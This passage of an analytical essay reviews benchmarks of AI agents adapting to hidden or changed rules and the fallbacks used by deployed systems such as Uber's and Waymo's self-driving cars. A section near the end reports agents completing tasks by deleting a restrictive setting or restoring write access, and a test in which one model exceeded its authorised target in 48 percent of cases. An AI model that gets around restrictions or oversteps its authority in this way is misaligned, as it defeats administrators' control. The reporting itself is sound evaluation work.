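GPT-5.5's scores need particular care because it helped build and screen the tasks. AGNI discarded any altered task that GPT-5.5 failed eight times in a row. A task that it had a 10 percent chance of solving would be discarded with probability 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. This removed many of the changes that GPT-5.5 found hardest, so its real gap may be larger than measured. However, AGNI aimed the changes at GPT-5.5's habits, which could have put it at a disadvantage. This bias is probably small, since more than 90 percent of the test attempts interacted with the changed component.

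Singh and colleagues also selected the task pairs to cover a range of difficulties. The gaps are useful for comparing models, but they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary software update would cause an agent to fail.

### From noticing a change to acting on it

Telling the models what had changed, without advising them how to respond, helped all seven on Endless Terminals. It closed 71.7 percent of the gap on average, and between 59.2 and 82.1 percent for individual models. Most of the gap therefore came from having to discover the change during the task. The rest remained even when the models knew what had changed, so a stated change still causes some of the difficulty that Wu and colleagues found in 2023.

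To discover a changed rule, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose the cause and revise its strategy. Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label how far each attempt got. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6 and 80.0 percent of attempts. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5 percent of attempts, against 55.3 percent for Grok-4.20, and revised its strategy in 77.5 percent, against 47.1 percent. Weaker models more often repeated the command that had failed. GPT-5.5 was also labelling its own attempts, so small differences would mean little, but the differences in diagnosis and revision are large.

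The broad labels used in SAIL-ON did not significantly help agents adapt. A useful diagnosis here is more specific and identifies the blocked command or the wrong setting, but an agent doesn't always need the full explanation. In one task, a script would not start because AGNI had added an invisible character to its first line. GPT-5.4-mini never found the character, but it guessed that the first line or the line endings were at fault and ran the script another way.

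More reasoning before each action helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on altered tasks rose from 41.5 percent at low reasoning effort to 61.9 percent at high effort. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7 percent, and fell to 70.8 percent at high effort.

### Training on altered environments

If agents fail because their training environments always behaved as expected, developers could train them on environments that don't. Singh and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, mainly using a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO. The ordinary training set contained 8,000 unaltered tasks, and the others were the same size but replaced half of these with altered environments. "Share kept" is success on the altered Endless Terminals tasks divided by success on the originals.

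| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, GRPO | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, a different method (ECHO) | 68.7% | 26.3% | 38% |
| Altered versions of some tasks, originals of others | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| Original and altered versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| The same, with the model naming the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

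Training on altered environments more than doubled success on altered tasks compared with ordinary GRPO training, and reduced success on the original tasks little or not at all. In the last row, the model also had to state whether each action was meant to execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify something. Extra rewards for particular patterns of these actions helped little, and one of these rewards cut success on altered tasks to 25.1 percent.

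Singh and colleagues conclude that ordinary training does not narrow the adaptation gap, but this depends on how the gap is measured. With ECHO, the gap grew from 29.2 to 42.4 points, while the share of performance the agents kept nearly doubled.

The test tasks were new to the trained model, but AGNI had generated their changes by the same method it used for the training tasks. On TB-Lite, where the original tasks came from another source, success on altered tasks rose only from 2.7 to 5.0 percent. Lehman and colleagues' objection to training on chess variants applies here in a weaker form. GPT-5.5 can invent changes that no engineer listed, which widens the range of training, but the experiment doesn't test changes that GPT-5.5 would not invent.

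### Twenty games with unfamiliar rules

An agent in a terminal can draw on much of what it already knows about how computers normally behave. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) consists of 20 text games in which prior knowledge is misleading or of little help. In one game, hard work does nothing for the player's career, but taking a co-worker's lunch brings a promotion closer. The agent receives a goal and a list of available actions, and has to discover the other rules by playing. It plays the five hardest games ten times each and the others five times each. It can carry over what it has learned from one attempt to the next, but its parameters θ stay fixed.

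A score of 100 is the best possible result in 14 of the games and an estimated or partly proven maximum in the other six. The peak is the highest score in a series of attempts, averaged over three separate series for each agent. The mean covers every attempt, and the gain is the difference in score between late and early attempts. The five hardest games count for half of the total.

| Player | Peak | Mean | Gain |
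|---|---|---|---|
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 with the Claude Code harness | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| Top three humans in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | +18.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra with OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 with OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the Codex harness | 74.3 | 54.8 | +22.2 |
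| GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| All humans | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini with OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best humans reached higher peaks than any agent. But they picked the best human separately for each game, from 21 to 30 college students, so the top row may combine results from twenty different people. For the agents, they averaged the peaks from three series instead of taking the highest.

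Picking the best player from a large group gives a higher score even if the players differ only in luck. Suppose 25 equally skilled players have peak scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 43.6 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of them would score about 83 on average. Some of the top players were no doubt more skilled, but the comparison can't separate their skill from their luck. The average participant had a lower peak than ten of the eleven models tested with OpenCode.

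The human average may understate what people can do when they keep trying. The students received extra pay only for the highest scores, and some seem to have stopped investigating. In a game where players predicted the output of an unknown machine, the two best players ran a total of 57 tests in the first round and none in the fifth. The students also could not use code, while one agent wrote a program to find the machine's hidden formula.

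Li and colleagues suggest that people reach higher peak scores because they vary their strategies more. In games that stayed the same from one attempt to the next, consecutive series of actions had an average similarity of 0.54 for the top three humans and 0.66 for agents using Opus 5. After a drop in score, the humans set a new personal best on the next attempt 33 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the agents. This second comparison is weak because it includes only 39 drops by humans, and Li and colleagues had selected those players for their high scores.

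Agents sometimes limited their own options. In one game, players combine gems into more valuable ones. After one combination failed, an agent that summarised its experience into instructions added a rule against a whole class of combinations, including some it had never tried. Its score reached 83 on the third attempt and stayed there. A full record of play would at least have preserved the evidence needed to correct the rule, but keeping full records did not always lead to better scores. Of six memory methods, it produced the highest peak score with the model Kimi K3, but two summarising methods did better with Opus 5.

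In ten of the games, the characters, menus or layouts change between attempts while the rules stay the same. For example, an agent that serves dishes to a fussy king has to learn what he dislikes, because remembering a dish's position on the menu won't help on the next attempt. Li and colleagues compared these games with versions where nothing changed. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement fell from 4.90 points per attempt to 2.23 when the details changed, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. Opus 5, the stronger model, seems to have learned more about the rules and less about details specific to one attempt.

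An agent could also fail after learning the rules. Opus 5 worked out which guests could not share parts of a haunted inn, but it assigned rooms without planning ahead and left nowhere safe for a guest who arrived later.

### Games without instructions or a stated goal

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, also hides the goal. It consists of small two-dimensional puzzle games with no instructions. According to the launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player has to work out how each game behaves and what counts as winning. To do this, the player must explore, build a model of the game, set a goal, and plan how to reach it.

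An agent's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people, so it can't do well by trying everything. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

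At the test's release in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5 percent. The low start was partly deliberate. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which appeared before the release, says the games should be "easy for humans, hard for AI". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on unpublished games with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

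TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Those two figures come from different harnesses, and the comparable increase is from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. That is still a large improvement on a test whose best score was close to zero six months earlier.

### What the harness adds

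OpenAI had found the effect of the harness in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. After every action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves with brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the context exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to interpret the game again at each step. When OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

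ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels results by harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
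| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness made more difference than the reasoning setting. We would expect this if the agent learns the rules in its context, because a better model of the game is of little use if most of it disappears after each move. The Provider Adapter harness lets the agent keep its thoughts between moves, as people do, but doesn't supply the rules of any game, so its result is fair evidence that Astra can discover them.

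ARC Prize still reports the Standard result because it tests every company's model through the same simple interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That result is useful for comparing models, but testing whether a deployed agent can learn hidden rules requires the harness it will actually use. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in their games, where GPT-5.6 Sol's peak rose from 57.0 to 74.3 when the harness changed.

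With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI learned to finish the games.

Astra's notes help explain how it learned so quickly. It recorded the objects, rules and unfinished plans of each game in a compact notation of its own. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and wrote one to check its predictions against what happened. Unlike HYDRA, Astra built its own model of each game, so it could represent kinds of rules that no designer had written in.

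These results count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that renewed tests would show that machines cannot cope with unfamiliar sequences. Small games are not complex systems in their sense, but if that excuses the results, the failure they predict should not appear in games like these. Anyone can learn the format by practising on the 25 public games, which may explain some of the success but is unlikely to explain all of it, because each unpublished game has its own rules and goal.

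Astra is no longer the newest model. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on tests of coding and business tasks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, but those tests don't measure how an agent learns hidden rules.

### What designed puzzles leave out

None of these three tests covers Senator's original case, a rule change in the middle of a game. In ARC-AGI-3 and Learn2Play Bench, the rules are hidden but stay the same. AGNI alters the environment before the agent starts, so the agent's outdated knowledge comes from training, not from earlier in the same run. If an agent's context contained a long record of success under the old rules, the agent might find it harder to abandon them. But the context would also contain evidence of the change, so it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

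Every puzzle also has a solution. AGNI removes tasks that GPT-5.5 never solves, and people have solved ARC Prize's games. An agent that always assumes a task is solvable can therefore do well on both. In an open world that assumption may be wrong, and the agent should then stop or report the problem, which these scores don't reward.

A mistake in the games only uses up actions or loses points, so an agent can learn that something is dangerous by trying it. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed, deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and says that Astra's result is not proof of general intelligence. Singh and colleagues say that their tasks don't show how agents would cope with several changes at once or with very long tasks.

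AGNI's success rate also doesn't separate an agent that repairs a fault from one that gets around a safeguard. One altered computer had a setting that stopped it from searching for software packages, and the successful agent deleted the setting. In another case, the agent could adapt by restoring write access to a folder that had become read-only. On a real computer, an administrator might have imposed either restriction on purpose, so training on such tasks could reward getting around safeguards as well as repairing faults.

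Singh and colleagues note that an agent may complete a task by violating a constraint, and suggest testing whether agents respect access boundaries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of this kind, in which models faced difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target in 48 percent of cases, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI designed the test after an incident involving its own agents, so Astra's result doesn't establish how it would treat a different kind of boundary.

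## Unforeseen conditions in deployed systems and their fallbacks

A mistake by a self-driving car or a bank's trading program can do lasting harm, so engineers give deployed systems a fallback, an action to take when the system's answer should not be relied on. A program that reads X-rays can leave a scan unlabelled, a car can stop in a safe place, and either can ask a person for help. Each fallback has drawbacks, so designers also have to decide when the system should use it.

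### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best policy for a classifier in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a right answer costs 0, a wrong answer costs 1, and declining to answer costs *d*. If the most probable class has probability *p*, answering costs 1 − *p* on average. Declining is cheaper if 1 − *p* is greater than *d*, so the classifier should decline when

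*p* < 1 − *d*.

If asking a radiologist is a tenth as bad as a wrong diagnosis, *d* is 0.1 and the program should ask whenever its highest probability is below 0.9. The average loss from answering is 0.05 when that probability is 0.95, which is less than the 0.1 loss from asking, and 0.15 when it is 0.85, which is more.

The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. The last two rows of the table show what happens when they are wrong.

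| Program's confidence | True chance of being right | Average cost of answering | Cost of asking | Chow's rule | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | answer | answer |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.10 | ask | ask |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | answer | ask |
| 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.10 | ask | answer |

Novel cases can produce much larger errors. For example, a classifier may be 99 percent confident that an airplane is a cat. Under the rule, it then answers, for a loss of 1 instead of the 0.1 from pausing. The rule is also more sensitive to errors in confidence when mistakes cause severe harm. If a mistake is 10,000 times as bad as a pause, the threshold is 99.99 percent. A program that reports this confidence but is right only 99.9 percent of the time makes ten times as many mistakes as its designers expect.

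Chow's rule also treats every case separately and assumes that declining to decide always carries the same penalty. Neither assumption held when a large part of San Francisco lost power in 2025.

### An online grocer in March 2020

A fallback can do harm when a system correctly detects something unusual but misidentifies the cause. *This is not a drill* (Kahn, 2020) describes how Ocado, a British online grocer, used machine-learning security software to detect abnormal behaviour on its website. The software mistook a sudden flood of visits for a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker overwhelms a site with requests.

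When the COVID-19 pandemic reached Britain, traffic to the site rose to four times its previous peak in the company's 20-year history. The software classified the surge as an attack and moved to block the visitors, but human managers stopped it. This brief account comes from a company spokesman and may be incomplete.

The detector correctly flagged the traffic as unprecedented, but the action attached to the alarm depended on a relationship between surges and attacks that the pandemic had changed. This illustrates Lehman and colleagues' warning that detecting an anomaly does not settle what to do next. The managers knew why people were suddenly buying groceries online, but the software had no input containing that information.

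Kahn also reports that some AI-driven investment strategies did much worse than expected that month. Companies had introduced most such trading programs within the previous five years, so their training data might not have included even the 2008 financial crisis.

Jay Schuren, a data scientist at DataRobot, gave Kahn several suggestions for making such models less fragile. One is to use percentage changes as inputs instead of prices. If a price jumps from 100 to 150 and stays there, a model that uses the price keeps receiving inputs outside the range it was trained on, while the daily percentage change is unusual only on the day of the jump. Another is to keep two models, an efficient one for normal times and a less efficient but sturdier one as a fallback for extreme events. A person or an automated system must still decide when to switch.

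Since 2020, historical data have included a pandemic, which can mislead models trained on them. Schuren warned that a model trained on the panic buying might treat it as normal, even though people who had stockpiled toilet paper would soon buy less than usual. In *How to Estimate a Vector Autoregression after March 2020* (2022), the economists Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri found that dropping the extreme months could be acceptable for estimating how economic variables usually affect each other, but that forecasts made this way greatly understated the uncertainty. They instead kept those months and allowed the shocks in them to be much larger.

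### The death of a pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road, away from a crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel as the fallback. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

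The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" before briefly settling on "bicycle". It used the class to predict her path. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lane, and it often treated "other" objects as stationary. It did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the class changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to detect that she was steadily crossing the road.

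The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. But Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms had been causing unnecessary emergency stops. The design relied on the operator to take over, but she had been looking at her phone. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

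At 44 miles per hour (19.7 meters per second), a car that brakes at 7 meters per second squared stops in roughly 19.7²/14, or about 28 meters. At full speed, it covers that distance in 1.4 seconds, so braking at any point in the first four seconds after detection could have stopped the car in time. Even braking 1.2 seconds before the impact would have reduced its speed to below 20 miles per hour, ignoring the short delay before brakes take effect.

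People often cross roads away from crosswalks, so Herzberg's crossing was foreseeable rather than a black swan, but the designers had not included such cases. The car could have avoided her without identifying her correctly, by braking for any object moving into its path. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigation, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

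Uber later changed the software to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and brake without the earlier one-second delay. Uber also left Volvo's braking system on. The company sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in 2020, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

These repairs address the software, but the accident also shows a problem with handing control to a person. Someone who watches a car drive itself for hours without incident is likely to stop paying attention, and no one can take over in a fifth of a second. Some companies now operate robotaxis with nobody behind the wheel. These cars can stop and send a question to a person elsewhere, who has more time to answer.

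### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The robotaxi company Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that they should proceed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that remote staff advise the car but do not take control of it.

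Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and staff took longer to answer them. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. At 5:46, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

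Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without help. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates how many were caused by dark signals.

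The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 robotaxis entered the area and that some stopped more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, both mistakenly describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

The smaller number of cars still caused serious problems. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

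This was a rare event under known rules, and the cars had the right rule for a dark traffic signal. The fallback caused much of the trouble. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

### When many cars need help at once

On an ordinary day, a small staff can support a large fleet. Suppose each of 800 cars needs help 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. On average, eight cars need help at once, with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so a staff of 70 would almost never all be busy. Knight's fire insurer relies on the same independence, which fails when one event affects everyone, as when a single fire burns down a whole city.

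KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars across the country. Suppose that during a power cut, all 70 help 800 cars in one city, and each request takes one assistant half a minute. Together they can answer 140 requests a minute. The table shows the result if requests arrive evenly.

| Driving time between requests | Cars stopped at once | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|
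| 10 minutes | 38 | 30 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 100 | 43 seconds |
| 2 minutes | 520 | 3 minutes 43 seconds |

In the last row, each car gets an answer every 5.7 minutes (800/140). It drives for two of those minutes and waits for the rest. Halving the driving time from ten minutes to five barely changes the length of a stop, but cutting it further to two leaves most of the fleet standing still. These figures are invented, but they show why the cars could have little trouble for five hours and then come to a halt within an hour.

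A real queue can be worse, because stopped cars block other cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that images of the outage showed robotaxis blocking one another. Staff might then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each car separately. Smith also suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

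In Chow's rule, a longer queue raises *d*, the relative penalty for asking. If delays raise *d* from 0.1 to 0.3, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and a car that is 80 percent confident should proceed without asking. Waymo said it had set its confirmation procedure out of caution during its early deployment and was adapting it to its current scale. The penalty for asking had risen as the fleet grew, but the procedure had not changed to match. Lowering the threshold is still unattractive at an intersection, where a wrong decision could kill someone.

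Giving the cars better information is safer. Suppose a signal looks dark on camera, but one time in five it is working and glare hides the light. The odds that it is dark are 4 to 1. If the car also receives data showing that the neighbourhood has lost power, and this multiplies the odds by 100, they rise to 400 to 1. The car's confidence can then exceed a strict threshold without human help.

Waymo's fix uses this kind of information. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals alerts its staff. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a Waymo manager as saying that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance about dark signals.

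Smith questions whether stopping in a traffic lane counts as a safe fallback at all. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue. In the industry's standard classification, a level 4 car can reach this state on its own, while a level 3 car relies on a person to take over. Smith says a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3. One stopped car may present little risk, but the risk depends on how many others have stopped and whether an ambulance is behind them.

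He also points out that a power cut could have disabled wireless communication, leaving the cars with no remote help. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argued that after such a response to a blackout, regulators should require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote staff in case of a catastrophic failure.

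### From the power cut to the floods

California adopted new rules in April 2026, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer emergency workers within 30 seconds. Local officials can close an area to self-driving cars, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes. These rules apply whatever the danger is, so they should help in emergencies that nobody has listed, as long as communications are working.

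Later failures had different causes. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that cars idling in holiday traffic that July ran out of power and blocked the road for hours. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) adds that as Waymo expanded to 15 US cities, its cars kept encountering situations they had no script for.

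Floods were a recurring problem for Waymo's robotaxis. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some had driven into flooded roads in Texas. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo issued a software update, but a car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. On November 18, central San Francisco had the most rain for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had monitored the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but at least five cars still got stuck. One passenger waited half an hour before staff moved her car remotely.

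The following Monday, Waymo stopped its service at 4 a.m., ahead of further storms. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads." Withdrawing the fleet early avoids both the flooded streets and a surge of requests, but it requires a forecast, which is possible days ahead for a storm but not for a substation fire or an earthquake. If many people came to depend on robotaxis, withdrawing them during an evacuation would itself be a serious disruption.

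Waymo's record partly supports Taleb's complaint that people learn overly specific lessons from the last surprise. Marking a blackout region doesn't help a car in deep water. But Waymo could extend the alert for a surge in requests to other causes, and its decision to withdraw early suggests it learned a more general lesson from its earlier stoppages. Five stuck cars did far less harm than the hundreds of stops in December, though the two events were too different for a fair comparison.

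### Rehearsing rare events

Simulation lets engineers test how a system responds to an event before it occurs, without endangering anyone. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates driving scenes from written descriptions and other instructions. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind program that generates interactive worlds. The Waymo model produces camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Waymo's examples included a tornado, an elephant on the road and a flooded street.

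A generated scene is useful if it contains whatever makes the real situation difficult. A car trained on a simulated elephant may also learn to avoid other large, unfamiliar obstacles. But the generator learned from existing video and driving data, so it may misrepresent how water moves or how deep it looks in exactly the rare cases where engineers have no real data to check it. Waymo's cars got stuck in floods after the company had demonstrated a simulated one, which shows that having such a tool is not enough. It doesn't prove that the simulation failed, because a company can generate a scene without training its cars on it thoroughly.

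Before the power cut, each car could have passed every simulated test at a dark signal, including asking for help and waiting for the answer. The trouble appeared only when hundreds of cars shared one group of remote assistants. To find it in advance, engineers would have had to simulate the fleet, the staff, the telephone line for emergency workers and the traffic together. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had called for this broader kind of planning, covering overwhelmed assistants and lost communications.

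In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues propose tests that push systems until they break, including simulations of shocks that permanently change an environment and of environments in which a system's own actions affect what happens next. They cite the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading programs reacted to unusual prices with trades that moved prices further, and about a trillion dollars of stock value disappeared within minutes. A test that replayed recorded prices could not reproduce this, because the recorded prices would not respond to the program's trades.

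They also think that matching human performance is too low a standard, since groups of people coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. They argue for simulation on the grounds that a system becomes more robust with experience of unusual situations. This is reasonable, and the results from agents trained on AGNI's altered computers give it some support. But in the same experiment the benefit was much smaller on tasks from a different source, so training on one set of surprises is only weak evidence that a system will handle others.

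### Systems meant to gain from shocks

Taleb later coined the word "antifragile" for things that improve when exposed to shocks, as muscles do with exercise. Jin (2024), in *Preparing for Black Swans*, proposes antifragility as a goal for machine learning and defines it mathematically. A program chooses an action *aₜ* at each step *t* and receives a loss ℓₜ(*aₜ*). Its dynamic regret is

*R* = Σ ℓₜ(*aₜ*) − Σ ℓₜ(*uₜ*),

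where *uₜ* is the action used for comparison, such as the best one at that step. Regret therefore measures how much worse the program does than someone who always knew the best action. *V* measures how much the environment changes, for example by adding up how far the best action moves from one step to the next.

Jin calls a system antifragile if its regret is *h*(*V*), where *h* rises less and less steeply as *V* grows. For example, if *h*(*V*) is √*V*, raising *V* from 100 to 400 doubles the regret from 10 to 20, whereas regret proportional to *V* would quadruple. The definition also has an order *K*, the number of steps for which the best action stays the same. A smaller *K* makes antifragility harder to achieve, and Jin notes that order 1 implies a capacity for perfect prediction.

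This is weaker than Taleb's idea. If *V* can grow without limit, a curve of this kind that never falls below zero can't turn downwards, so more change never reduces the regret. Each additional shock does the system less harm, but the definition doesn't require the system to end up better off than in a calm world.

Even the weaker goal is impossible if changes are unpredictable. Suppose a fair coin decides each day whether the best action is left or right, and a wrong choice incurs a loss of 1. Any program is wrong on half the days on average. The best action also changes on about half the days, so regret grows in proportion to *V*. Jin accepts such limits but argues that real environments often have structure a program could exploit, such as hidden states that signal a coming change. He also warns that assuming smooth or predictable change may exclude the surprises the system should prepare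 for.

Jin proposes learning from small, recoverable failures, simulations and disturbances that occur anyway, with conventional safeguards in place, rather than exposing hospitals or power grids to random shocks. A robotaxi fleet can learn this way because engineers can send the repair for one car's failure to every other car. But because the cars share software, they may also all fail in the same way at the same time. Small failures can also be misleading. Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked well in smaller power cuts, but those didn't show what would happen in a large one.

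### Whether AI can prepare financial supervisors

Jon Danielsson, Robert Macrae and Andreas Uthemann apply the problem of unknown unknowns to finance in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2022). They accept that AI can help authorities with routine supervision, such as checking whether individual banks follow the rules. They doubt that it can protect the financial system as a whole. Together with later work by Danielsson and Uthemann, their argument runs roughly as follows:

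1. Systemic crises are rare, occurring about once in 43 years in a typical developed country, so there are few examples to learn from.
2. Crises share broad causes, such as excessive borrowing and a rush to safety, but each differs in the details that a supervisor would need to act on.
3. Banks and traders respond to supervision. If an AI system watches one kind of risk closely, they have a reason to take risks elsewhere, and past data no longer describe their behaviour.
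4. Nobody can fully state the goal in advance. In a severe crisis, governments may suspend rules, change laws and decide who will bear the losses.
5. An AI supervisor would therefore concentrate on the risks in its data and could miss the one that causes the next crisis.

They add that if many institutions use similar AI systems, those systems may buy and sell at the same time and make booms and crashes larger. This resembles the problem of many cars needing help at the same time.

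Step 3 is the most persuasive part of the argument because it doesn't depend on the quality of today's AI. The Go program KataGo lost to attackers who searched for its weaknesses, even though the rules of Go never changed. A financial supervisor faces opponents who can also invent new products. More data would not solve this, because the data come from people who were responding to the previous form of supervision.

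Steps 1 and 2 are a weaker argument for relying on people, because human supervisors have also lived through few crises and most failed to foresee the one in 2008. Danielsson and colleagues reply that people can reason from history and general principles when data are lacking, and that others can understand and question people's decisions. Language models have since reduced the first advantage, because their training text includes accounts of many crises and theories about them. They can also revise their beliefs during a task, as GPT-6 Astra did in games with hidden rules. However, those games let a player explore and fail, and a supervisor can't cause banking crises to learn how they work.

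Simulation could produce more examples of market crises, as it produced rare heatwaves for weather models. But simulating a market requires assumptions about how frightened people and competing programs will behave, whereas a weather model can use known physics. Simulated markets can help supervisors find weaknesses under many different assumptions, but they can't show which assumptions are correct.

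Another reply is that supervisors can limit the damage without predicting its cause. A bank with more capital can absorb losses from a property crash, a fraud or a war, much as an airliner's extra fuel helps with many kinds of delay. An AI system could help estimate how much capital is needed and where losses would spread, while people remain responsible for deciding who should bear them. This leaves steps 3 and 4 in place, but it reduces the harm from failing to predict the next crisis.

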